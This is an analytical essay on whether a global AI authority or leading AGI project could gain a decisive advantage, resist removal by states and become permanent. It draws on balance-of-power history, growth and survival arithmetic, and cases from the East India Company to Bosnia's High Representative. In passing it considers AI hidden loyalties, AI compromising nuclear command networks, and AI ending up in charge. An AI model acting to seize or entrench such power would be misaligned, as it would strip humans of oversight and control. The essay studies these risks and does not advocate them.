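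### How often coalitions have stopped a dominant power

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz believed that domination by one state had led back to a balance of power in every century anyone could examine. Most of the evidence comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. But theorists based the idea on European history, so more European cases can't show that it holds elsewhere. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, therefore tested the idea in other times and places. A companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), presents eight case studies: the Assyrian empire, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, the Roman constitution, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The researchers examined whether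 power became balanced and, where it didn't, whether states had tried to balance it.

Domination was the outcome "over and over again". Kaufman and colleagues count a system as dominated when one state has political and military control over most of it, so a few independent neighbours can remain, as the Parthians did beside Rome. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon reviews four books on the subject and concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. A weaker version might still hold, in which states face pressure to resist a dominant power but often fail to stop it.

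Coalitions can fail because each state would rather leave the fighting to others, since a successful coalition protects every state that fears the dominant power, including those that contributed nothing. A state on the front line may also prefer submission to destruction, and governments may disagree about who the real threat is. A clever conqueror can exploit these problems. In the fourth and third centuries BC, rival Chinese states repeatedly allied against Qin, but Qin repeatedly broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, and by 221 BC it had conquered all of its rivals.

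The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe's balance of power also survived because powers at its edge, above all Russia and the United States, intervened against whichever state was rising at the centre. A worldwide authority would leave no outside powers to intervene against it.

The eight cases may still make resistance look more hopeless than it is. Ancient conquerors gained farmland that fed their next army, but scholars dispute whether conquest is profitable in a modern economy. People today also care strongly about national self-government, a concern that helped end Europe's colonial empires. None of the states in these cases had nuclear weapons.

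### How an AGI project could become a world government

Forethought describes how the first AGI project could become an accidental world government. If the AGI reliably obeys the project's governing board, the board also controls any systems the AGI helps to build. If those soon include a superintelligence, and nobody else has an equivalent, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless other countries act quickly. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project would then decide what happened to the world, and nobody could force it to publish its models or hand them to political leaders, though it could choose to.

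Forethought thinks a burst of AI progress is fairly likely, though perhaps not one large enough for this. Superintelligence also might not bring military power so quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A superintelligence might design a new weapon quickly, but someone would still have to mine the metal and build the factory, and other countries might notice.

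Whether a project could take over also depends on who runs it. In Forethought's account, a private company is the least likely to take over, because its own government can watch it and seize control. No higher power can do that to a government, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leading country shared its AI. A coalition of governments is harder to stop because it has more military power, may contain the entire chip supply chain, and leaves fewer potential adversaries outside.

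Members of a coalition could restrain one another, but every country that joins is one fewer to restrain the project from outside. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all belonged, outsiders could withhold little that the project needed. The members would then be the main check on the project, and only while they controlled something it couldn't do without.

Forethought also expects some outsiders to panic. A country that thought a rival project was about to rule it might steal the project's models, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the project's sites. Forethought therefore recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. This could prevent a war, but it would also weaken outsiders' motive to unite while they still could, much as Qin's separate deals did. The assurances would have to hold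 even after the project became too strong to punish. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI might make such promises binding, for instance if two countries verifiably constrained their automated armies to obey a treaty.

### How long states would have to act

In a hypothetical case, an authority starts with one ninth of the combined capability of the rest of the world. Its capability doubles every year, while everyone else's doubles every three years. The ratio of its capability to theirs therefore grows by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/3), or about 1.59, each year, so the authority catches up in about 4.8 years.

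More generally, if the authority doubles every *a* years and the rest of the world every *b* years, the authority catches up after log₂9 ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*b*) years, where log₂9 is about 3.17.

| Authority doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Authority draws level after | Authority is nine times stronger after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 3.5 years | 7.0 years |
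| 1 year | 3 years | 4.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 1 year | 18 months | 9.5 years | 19 years |
| 2 years | 3 years | 19 years | 38 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | Never | Never |

The authority's starting size matters much less than how fast it grows relative to the rest of the world. If it started with one ninety-ninth of the rest of the world's capability instead of one ninth, it would still catch up in about ten years. If the rest of the world could double its capability every eighteen months instead of every three years, it would have twice as long to act.

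These figures assume that the rest of the world acts together. If countries with half of the rest of the world's capability stayed out of the coalition, the authority would match the coalition after about 3.3 years. Governments would also need time to notice the problem and agree on a response. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and measures of its abilities are imprecise, so countries may disagree about who is ahead. If they took two years to agree that the authority was a threat and three more to decide what to do, they would act just after it had caught up.

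MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once robots replaced human labour, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. Doubling every year would be extraordinary for a large economy today. In one of their rough calculations, a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock pays for itself in less than six months. Other countries could grow this fast too if they had the same technology, so the authority would keep growing faster only if it stayed ahead or stopped others from using its technology. If the authority were a treaty inspectorate with no laboratory of its own, it might not grow this way at all.

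A leader can also pull away when everyone is on the same growth path. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant, but if growth keeps accelerating, the one that started first becomes larger relative to the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time *t* is e^(t²) and a leader one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is about 2.7 times larger at the start, 20 times larger after one unit of time, and 150 times larger after two.

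The leader might not have to attack anyone. It could buy up scarce minerals, or build solar farms at sea and in space before others saw their value. Other countries might even become richer in the meantime. Coalitions usually form in response to an invasion or the threat of one, and here there might be neither.

### What states could still use against the authority

A weak country can deter a much stronger one with nuclear weapons if enough of them would survive a first strike, and a single number for capability doesn't capture this. Rendall and colleagues describe a dispute about whether AI could end this protection. Some analysts worry that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle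 to overcome them.

Arithmetic gives Fearon some support. Suppose a country has forty hidden launchers, and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all forty only about 13% of the time. Even with a 99% chance against each launcher, at least one would survive in about a third of attacks. The country could also add decoys or more launchers.

However, the launchers might not fail independently. If an AI system broke into the network that carries launch orders, it might disable all forty at once. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Nobody can settle the dispute now, because it depends on the abilities of AI that doesn't exist yet. Even a mistaken belief that AI had made nuclear weapons vulnerable could be dangerous, since a frightened government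 might fire first in a crisis.

Nuclear weapons would also be better at protecting a country than at removing the authority. A government can credibly threaten to retaliate against an invasion, but hardly against the suspension of a data centre's licence or a refusal to amend the authority's charter. As long as the authority didn't invade anyone, it could get most of what it wanted without taking away states' nuclear weapons.

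The **chip supply** gives states more power early on than later. In the growth example, the authority's capability doubles every year and it draws level in 4.8 years. If suppliers cut it off at the start, and its capability then doubled every two years, it would need 19 years. If they cut it off after three years, it would draw level about ten years from the start. Chips it had already installed would keep working, and it might learn to make its own.

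States also control the **territory** where the authority's data centres would stand. A host country's police could occupy them or cut off their electricity unless the authority had guards able to stop them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This would make it harder for one host to capture the whole system, but it would also prevent any host from shutting the system down alone, unless the designers had given states off-switches.

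**Espionage** could help states catch up without repeating years of research, because a trained AI model is a file that spies can copy. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts think spying could make any lead short-lived. Soviet spies in the American atomic programme helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. But a country that stole the authority's AI would still need enough chips to run it, and the copy would become outdated unless the country could improve it. The stolen AI might also have a hidden loyalty to its makers.

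States with their own advanced AI would be the authority's most serious rivals, but building it might cause the disaster the authority was meant to prevent. Countries that fought Napoleon could copy his methods of raising an army without endangering everyone on Earth. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would encourage developers to neglect safety, and that the AI might end up in charge instead of any country. A coalition that matched the authority could restore the balance of power briefly and then lose control of its own AI.

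### Threatening to sabotage a monopoly

States might instead try to stop anyone from gaining a monopoly on advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. It could do this without a superintelligence of its own, as long as it had the means to damage someone else's project.

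Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that countries would carry out preventive attacks. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing might, but the leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looked harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a country might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

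So the threat would be most believable when the danger was already obvious, but by then the project might have dispersed its computers or learned to defend them. A single attack might also achieve little. In the growth example, destroying half of the authority's capability would set it back by eighteen months, and destroying 90% by about five years. Unless the attack led to a political settlement, the attackers would have to be ready to attack again.

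Sabotage could also stop an authority that most people wanted. A country determined to build forbidden AI could threaten the computers an inspectorate needed. If all the leading AI powers joined one project, few outsiders could carry out a threat against it. The members would have to keep the means to sabotage their own project, and its managers would have good security reasons to take those means away.

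### After the states have disarmed

While a global authority is forming, states still have armies, laboratories and chip factories, and their main difficulty is agreeing to use them to resist it. Once it rules, they may agree that it has to go but have already given up what they would need to remove it.

Even balance-of-power theory offers limited hope once such an authority is established. In the version that Kaufman and colleagues set out to assess, resistance to an established dominant power grows as its ability to enforce its position declines. Past empires often lost their advantage because rivals copied their weapons and ways of organising. An AI authority would try to stop its most important technology from spreading, so it might avoid this kind of decline.

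In 612 BC, an alliance of Babylonians and Medes destroyed Nineveh, the capital of the Assyrian Empire. Babylon had been under Assyrian control until it rebelled, while the Medes came from beyond the territory that Assyria ruled directly. Both had their own armies. Members trying to remove a global AI authority might have no comparable forces, and they would have no outside ally.

Disarmed countries have sometimes rearmed. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or an air force. Allied inspectors stayed until 1927, but German officers secretly trained with tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union. When Hitler announced conscription in 1935, Britain and France protested but didn't use force. Germany had kept its engineers and factories, found a partner beyond the inspectors' reach, and faced governments unwilling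 to fight. States under a worldwide authority might keep their engineers, but those engineers would have nowhere to work beyond the authority's reach, and war-weariness wouldn't weaken automated enforcement.

Much would depend on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to obtain a forbidden capability after it decides to break an agreement. Suppose a coalition needs eighteen months to build AI that can resist the authority, and inspectors discover the work after three months. The coalition then has to protect its laboratories for another fifteen months. Nuclear weapons could help protect them, because a threat to retaliate for bombing is more believable than a threat to start a nuclear war over the charter. If the coalition's members had given up their nuclear weapons along with their AI, they might have no way to keep the laboratories safe.

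Better algorithms could shorten the breakout time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of the computing power needed to build a dangerous system would have enough after a little over four years. But the estimate describes a period in which many companies and universities were competing to improve AI. Progress outside the authority would probably be slower if the authority had closed most of their laboratories or kept new discoveries secret.

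A treaty inspectorate without advanced AI would be fairly easy to resist, since its members' armies could expel the inspectors. A joint AGI project would be harder to remove unless its members kept something it couldn't replace. For example, one country might have the only factories that make the project's chips, and another might have the only machines for equipping those factories. Either country could slow the project by leaving, but only until the project learned to make the chips or machines itself. Members could enforce an expiry date in the project's charter much more easily if it fell before then.

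## How chartered companies and occupation authorities were ended

Expiry dates have helped to end armed authorities. The English East India Company ruled most of India with its own soldiers, and the British Parliament took away much of its power when its charter came up for renewal. Other bodies have also governed people who could not vote them out, including the administration of a king's private colony in Africa and the armies that occupied Japan and Germany after 1945. Nearly all of these authorities have ended, but the people they ruled rarely played much part in ending them.

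| Body | Period of rule | Who ended it | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | 1765–1858 | British Parliament | The British Crown |
| Dutch East India Company | 1602–1799 | A new Dutch government, after a revolution | The Dutch state |
| Congo Free State | 1885–1908 | Belgian parliament, under foreign pressure | Belgium |
| Occupation of Japan | 1945–1952 | The Allied governments | An elected Japanese government |
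| Occupation of West Germany | 1945–1955 | The United States, Britain and France | An elected West German government |
| UN administration of East Timor | 1999–2002 | UN Security Council | An elected Timorese government |
| Coalition Provisional Authority in Iraq | 2003–2004 | The United States | An appointed Iraqi government |
| High Representative in Bosnia | 1995 to the present | Nobody so far | Nothing so far |

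### The East India Company and Parliament

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia for fifteen years. Later charters allowed it to raise troops and make war. It was still mainly a trading business in 1757, when its army under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, who was in no position to refuse, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company could now pay its soldiers from taxes they helped to collect, which looks like the start of an authority that nobody could remove.

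Within seven years the East India Company was short of money. Its wars cost more than it expected, a famine that began in 1769 killed millions of people in Bengal, and the directors in London kept raising the dividend. When a banking crisis struck in 1772, the Company had to ask the British government for a loan.

Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions. That year's Regulating Act obliged the Company to show ministers its letters from India and to accept a governor-general and four councillors whom Parliament had named. The Company could pay shareholders no more than 6% until it repaid the loan. The new council worked badly. Three members from England repeatedly outvoted the governor-general, Warren Hastings. A letter could take six months to reach London, so ministers often learned of a war well after it had started.

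In 1783 Charles James Fox introduced a bill to put the East India Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company lobbied against it, and George III had it defeated in the House of Lords by letting members know that he would regard anyone who supported it as an enemy. The directors found William Pitt's India Act of 1784 easier to accept. It gave a government board of up to six members, the Board of Control, power to direct the Company's administration and army, while the directors kept the trade and the right to hand out jobs in India.

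Pitt's Act also declared that conquest in India was against the wishes of the British nation, but the Company conquered most of the subcontinent over the next seventy years. The House of Commons impeached Hastings for corruption and cruelty, but the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a trial that had begun in 1788. Parliament had gained control of the Company, but this did not give Indians any control over either institution.

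The Company's commercial rivals knew when its charter would expire and could prepare for that date. As the renewal of 1813 approached, merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports who wanted a share of the Asian trade petitioned Parliament against the monopoly. Parliament opened the India trade to them but let the Company keep its monopoly on tea and on trade with China. At the next renewal, in 1833, Parliament ended that monopoly too and required the Company to close its commercial business, but left it to govern India on the Crown's behalf for another twenty years.

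Parliament guaranteed the East India Company's shareholders 10.5% a year from Indian taxes, and promised to pay twice the face value of their stock if it bought them out after 1874. They would get their money whether or not the Company kept ruling India, so they had little reason to defend its rule. In 1853 Parliament renewed the Company's powers without a fixed term, which left Parliament free to end them at any time. It also opened posts in the Indian civil service to competitive examination, so the directors lost their most valuable privilege, which was choosing who got those posts.

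Indian soldiers at Meerut mutinied in May 1857 and marched to Delhi. Most of the Company's Bengal army rebelled or fell apart, and much of northern India rebelled too. The Company had more than 200,000 Indian troops and far fewer Europeans, so a general mutiny might well have driven the British out. But the Madras army and most of the Bombay army stayed loyal, Sikh and Gurkha soldiers fought on the British side, and the Crown sent regiments from Britain. The rebels lost, but the rebellion ruined the Company's reputation in London.

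Lord Palmerston's government introduced a bill to end the Company's rule. That government fell over an unrelated matter, and its Conservative successor passed a similar bill in August 1858. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a senior Company official, wrote a petition against abolition. He argued that ministers had held the final say over India for decades and shared the blame for whatever had gone wrong. His argument had some merit, but Parliament was judging its own conduct as well as the Company's and had the power to decide who would be punished.

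The Company did not use its army to resist. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived in England, within reach of English courts. Its officers were British subjects who could expect to keep their careers under the Crown. Some of its European soldiers protested because the government had transferred them to the Queen's service without asking them. The government offered them a discharge, and about 10,000 went home.

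The transfer to the Crown came eighty-five years after the Regulating Act, and Parliament did not dissolve what was left of the Company until 1874, when it could buy out the shareholders. Much of the administration carried on as before. The last governor-general under the Company became the first viceroy, and the directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the new council in London. India became independent in 1947.

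### Bankruptcy in the Dutch company and scandal in the Congo

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, could also raise armies and sign treaties, and its charter ran for fixed terms. For almost two centuries the Dutch government renewed the charter, often in return for money, without taking control of the company as the British did with theirs. The company's directors came from the same wealthy families that ran Dutch cities, so the people who could have refused to renew the charter had good reason to renew it.

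A war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 wrecked the Dutch East India Company's finances. It survived on government aid until 1795, when Dutch revolutionaries backed by a French army overthrew the old government. The new government replaced the directors with its own committee, let the charter lapse at the end of 1799, and took over the company's territories and its debts of more than 100 million guilders. The company had been close to bankruptcy for over a decade, but it was dissolved only after the government that supported it had been overthrown. Indonesians remained under colonial rule until the 1940s.

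Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, but from 1885 foreign governments recognised him as the personal ruler of the Congo Free State, where no parliament or higher government could overrule him. His officials and soldiers forced villagers to gather wild rubber, held their families hostage, and killed or mutilated people when villages failed to deliver enough. Nobody counted the dead, but many historians think millions died.

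Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping firm, saw from cargo records that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who collected the rubber. In 1903 the House of Commons called for action, and the British consul Roger Casement travelled up the Congo River collecting testimony, which the government published the next year. Missionaries showed photographs of mutilated children at public meetings in Britain and America. Leopold appointed his own commission of inquiry, and in 1905 it confirmed many of the accusations.

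Belgium had lent Leopold money in 1890 in return for an option to annex the Congo, but did not use the option when it first could, in 1901. In 1908, as the scandal damaged Belgium's reputation, the Belgian parliament took the colony from him. Belgium took on about 110 million francs of the colony's debts and granted Leopold another 50 million in gratitude for his sacrifices. Before the handover, his staff burned most of the colony's archives.

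The campaign ended Leopold's rule in about five years, while Parliament took eighty-five to end the East India Company's rule in India. But the campaign depended on evidence and voters that Leopold did not control. The worst violence declined under Belgium, although forced labour continued, and the Congo did not become independent until 1960.

### Occupiers who wanted to leave

In April 1951, President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had governed about eighty million Japanese for more than five years. They had quarreled over the Korean War, and the dispute had little to do with Japan. MacArthur flew home within a week. Although he had been the most powerful man in Japan, he depended on the United States for his soldiers and the money to pay them.

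The occupation of Japan ended on 28 April 1952, when a peace treaty took effect. By then the United States wanted Japan as an ally against the Soviet Union and did not want to keep paying to run the country. Japan had kept its own cabinet and parliament throughout, so a government was ready to take charge. But American troops stayed under a security treaty signed on the same day as the peace treaty, and the United States continued to rule Okinawa until 1972.

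West Germany had an elected government from 1949, and the United States, Britain and France ended their occupation in May 1955. They kept their rights over Berlin and over "Germany as a whole" because the Soviet Union held matching rights and no German settlement was possible without it. The four powers gave up these rights in a treaty that took effect in March 1991, after the country had reunified. The rights were minor compared with the occupiers' other powers, and most West Germans seldom noticed them, but ending them took thirty-six years longer because it needed the consent of governments on both sides of the Cold War.

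East Timor is the clearest case of power passing to the people it had governed. In 1999, militias backed by the Indonesian army wrecked the territory in revenge for a vote for independence. That October, the UN Security Council gave an administrator full legislative and executive authority there. Timorese leaders complained that they had too little say and pressed him to move faster. The Council had set an end date for his mandate and had to vote to extend it. Voters elected an assembly in 2001 and a president in April 2002, and the UN handed power to them on 20 May.

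In Iraq, the American-led Coalition Provisional Authority first planned to stay until Iraqis had a new constitution and an elected government. But Ali al-Sistani, the country's most influential Shia cleric, refused to accept a constitution written by people the occupiers had picked, and an insurgency was spreading. In November 2003 the authority agreed to leave by the end of June 2004, and it dissolved itself two days early. Iraqi pressure had made it leave sooner, but the government that replaced it was appointed, not elected. Abolishing the authority also changed much less than it would have if the American troops had left too. More than 130,000 of them stayed, and the authority's decrees remained in force, including one that protected foreign contractors from Iraqi courts.

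### The Bosnian office that missed its closing dates

The Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1995, created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. The Peace Implementation Council (PIC), a group of countries and organisations, supervises the work. In 1997 the PIC allowed the High Representative to make binding decisions and remove elected officials, as Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) explains. Paddy Ashdown, who held the post from 2002 to 2006, once dismissed nearly sixty people in a day.

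The PIC Steering Board (2006) told the Office of the High Representative (OHR) to prepare to close on 30 June 2007, subject to a review. At the review, the board moved the target to 30 June 2008. In February 2008, it stopped setting closing dates. Miroslav Lajčák, the High Representative at the time, said the process would now depend on policy objectives instead of dates (OHR, *Press conference by the High Representative Miroslav Lajčák*).

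Bosnia's leaders now had to meet five objectives and two conditions, known as "5+2". They had to divide public property between the central state and lower levels of government, settle who owned military property, finish carrying out an arbitration award on the district of Brčko, put public finances on a sound footing, and strengthen the rule of law. The country also had to sign an association agreement with the European Union, which it did in June 2008. The last condition, in the PIC Steering Board's *27.02.2008 PIC SB Political Directors* (2008), was a favourable assessment of Bosnia by the Board, which supervised the office and could therefore keep it open even if Bosnia met every other requirement.

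OHR blames the lack of progress on chronic disagreement among the main parties. The authorities of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of the country, want the office closed, and their assembly called for this in 2026. But according to Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN*, they also refuse to recognise court rulings on state property. This helps to keep the office open, because a settlement on state property is one of the five objectives.

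Christian Schmidt, the High Representative since 2021, announced in May 2026 that he would leave. He called it a personal decision (Aydogan, 2026, *UN's high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina announces resignation*), but a diplomatic source told Reuters that he was leaving under American pressure (News.at, *UNO-Sondergesandter für Bosnien-Herzegowina tritt zurück*). The Steering Board planned to appoint a successor by 14 July but could not agree on one. As of 1 December, the American diplomat Louis Crishock had been running the office since 1 July (Federalna, 2026, *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a*). He said he would use the full powers of the post until the board reached a consensus (N1, *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*).

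Unlike the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, the Bosnian office keeps working when governments can't agree on an appointment, because an acting official can do everything a permanent one can. A powerful sponsor may be able to push out the person in charge without ending the office.

Hardly anyone says Bosnia's Office of the High Representative should be permanent. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reported that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the EU and the United States both wanted it finally closed. Yet 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина* reported that most members of the Security Council still supported the office in October, and only Russia and China questioned its existence. In 2021 those two countries proposed closing it after a year, and the other thirteen members abstained.

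Supporters of Bosnia's Office of the High Representative (OHR) fear what would happen without it. Tanja Topić, who heads a German political foundation's office in Banja Luka, said in European Western Balkans' *What's the future of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?* (2026) that reforms go backwards when Bosnia's politicians are left to themselves. She may be right, but the OHR could be part of the reason, because politicians have less need to compromise if they expect a foreigner to make the unpopular decisions for them. These explanations are hard to tell apart while the OHR still exists.

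Financial pressure hasn't forced a decision on closing the office either. According to Mondo, its budget for 2026–27 is close to €6 million, about €700,000 of which is missing because some states haven't paid. The billions that governments spent occupying Iraq gave them a strong reason to leave, but they can keep the Bosnian office going almost indefinitely at this price. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports a proposal from Christopher Geidt, a member of the House of Lords, to appoint one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline. By December 2026, the office had stayed open more than nineteen years past its first closing date.

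### What made removal possible, and what an AI authority would lack

Five conditions helped to end these bodies:

- somebody above the body had the power to dismiss it;
- its mandate ran out unless somebody else renewed it;
- it depended on money or troops from outside;
- a scandal reached a public that was able to act;
- a successor was ready to take over.

No single condition was enough to end these bodies in every case. The Dutch East India Company had a charter with an expiry date and a government above it, and it still lasted almost two hundred years.

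A global AI authority would have no government above it. Its member states together could act as Parliament did toward the East India Company, but only while they could still enforce their decisions. Parliament never had to defeat the Company's army, because the directors and officers had too much to lose in Britain. Police could likewise arrest the directors of an AI authority where they lived, but only if the authority's machines did not protect them. The historical record is also biased, because a chartered company is by definition chartered by somebody, and most occupation authorities answer to governments at home. The fact that nearly all these bodies ended is therefore weak evidence about an authority that answers to nobody.

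States could easily write an expiry date into an AI authority's charter. Such dates worked in Britain because Parliament had to approve each renewal and the Company's rivals wanted its privileges. In Bosnia, the Steering Board postponed the date once and then replaced it with conditions that might never be met. The people running an AI authority could also argue for staying on these grounds, because the danger from advanced AI may never clearly pass.

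The East India Company's need for a loan in 1772 gave Parliament its first firm hold over the Company, even though the Company had its own army and tax revenue. An international AI monopoly might never need such a loan. It could sell services that the whole economy relied on, and it would not have to pay its machines or worry that they might mutiny. A treaty inspectorate funded by yearly contributions would be more like the UN mission in East Timor, and it would make nobody rich. All three colonial bodies enriched shareholders or a king, and each lasted for decades. The occupations made little or no money for the occupiers, and apart from the office in Bosnia, none governed for more than ten years.

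Leopold's critics needed evidence from outside his control and an audience he did not rule. A global authority would leave no foreign public to appeal to, but it might not control all the evidence. An accountant at a chip supplier might notice that the authority was buying far more chips than it admitted to using, much as Morel noticed the guns being shipped to the Congo.

Chartered companies and occupation authorities were easiest to replace where local government had survived, as in Japan. An AI inspectorate would leave national governments in place, so removing it would not require building new states. But if governments did not trust one another to control dangerous AI, they might keep renewing an authority that few of them liked, as they have in Bosnia.

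Those best able to remove a ruler may also want to rule in its place. Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium each took over a colony that had belonged to a company or a king, and each kept it for decades. A joint AGI project would be even more tempting to take over, because whoever overthrew it might get its AI. States that wanted to end such a project rather than take it over would have to agree beforehand to destroy its most dangerous systems or share control of them.

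The comparison makes the position of people under a global AI authority look worse than it would be. Indians could not vote in Britain, nor the Congolese in Belgium, so they depended on foreigners to take up their cause. A global AI authority would govern the citizens of its own member states, including rich democracies. Voters there who objected to the authority could press their governments to withhold money and staff. States would also negotiate the authority's charter before it had any power, whereas Bengal had no say in the East India Company's charter of 1600. These advantages would be greatest if the authority were an inspectorate that depended on its members.

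## Arguments that no such authority could become irreversible

Many people who doubt that an AI authority could become irreversible start by arguing that states negotiating its charter before it has any power can refuse to give it much. Others point out that every earlier regime eventually ended, or that AI spreads too slowly for anyone to stay far ahead. Several of these arguments are good reasons to expect a weak or short-lived authority, but they less easily show that its subjects could get rid of it.

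### Would states ever grant the power?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan failed even though Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has inspectors but no troops. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

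Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an AI authority would face the same resistance. He criticises AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power. Both countries might fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. The United States would probably reject a deal that let China catch up, while China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspectors can find out whether a country has broken the deal, but they can't give it a reason to stay in. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control. AI 2040 itself gives its plan only a 3–15% chance of happening.

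However, governments sometimes agree in an emergency to things they would otherwise refuse. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to make financing terrorism a crime. It left enforcement to national governments, so even then states kept control of their police. A disaster caused by AI might lead them to give up more control, because a single country that refused to cooperate could cause the next disaster.

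Emergency powers can also shrink again. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give two American examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted encryption software, but court rulings and executive decisions later lifted most of the restrictions. In both cases, people who did not depend on the security agencies could overrule them. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI would instead keep growing, since each advance would create a case for stricter ones.

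An authority might also not need states to grant it power, because a joint AGI project could become stronger than its own members. They would object because they value their sovereignty, but that doesn't explain how they would stop it. The argument from sovereignty is therefore a good reason to think that a powerful inspectorate is unlikely, but a weaker reason to think that an accidental world government is. It also doesn't address whether people could remove an authority that already existed.

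### The arithmetic of collapse

No government has lasted forever, and a small yearly risk of collapse is enough to explain why. If an authority has a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving *t* years is 0.99^*t*, which falls to one half after about 69 years. A median lifespan of 1,000 years would require a yearly chance of about 0.07%.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Median life | Chance of lasting 80 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
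|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 2% | Almost none |
| 1% | 69 years | 45% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 67% | 0.7% |
| 0.07% | About 1,000 years | 95% | 50% |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

According to Friedman, AI 2040 gives about a 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That implies a yearly risk of roughly 6% and a median life of less than eleven years.

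To last much longer, an authority would have to reduce nearly every cause of collapse, because the risks roughly add up. Suppose the 1% annual risk of collapse consists of five equal risks: foreign war, a succession struggle, a popular revolt, a coup by insiders, and natural disaster. If AI removed four of them and left the fifth unchanged, the authority's median lifespan would be only about 350 years. To raise it to 1,000 years, AI would also have to cut the fifth risk by about two thirds.

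AI might not remove every threat to a worldwide authority, and it would add one, since a single fault in shared software could disable the whole authority. Foreign attack, which Karnofsky thinks is the hardest threat to remove, would already be gone. He also lists a gentler cause of change, many governments' desire to improve people's lives, but he expects it to fade as fewer improvements remain to be made.

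There is no good data on how long a regime with neither foreign neighbours nor human soldiers would last, because every regime in the historical record had both. This uncertainty weakens the sceptics' case. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of collapse is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The correct method is to work out the authority's chance of lasting 1,000 years at each rate and then average the results, which gives about 45%. Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give less than 1%. Even someone who thought the lower rate only 10% likely should put the chance at about 9%. To dismiss the possibility, a sceptic has to be very confident that AI could not make an authority extremely secure, and the fall of Rome or the Soviet Union doesn't justify that confidence.

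### What frightened people don't tell their rulers

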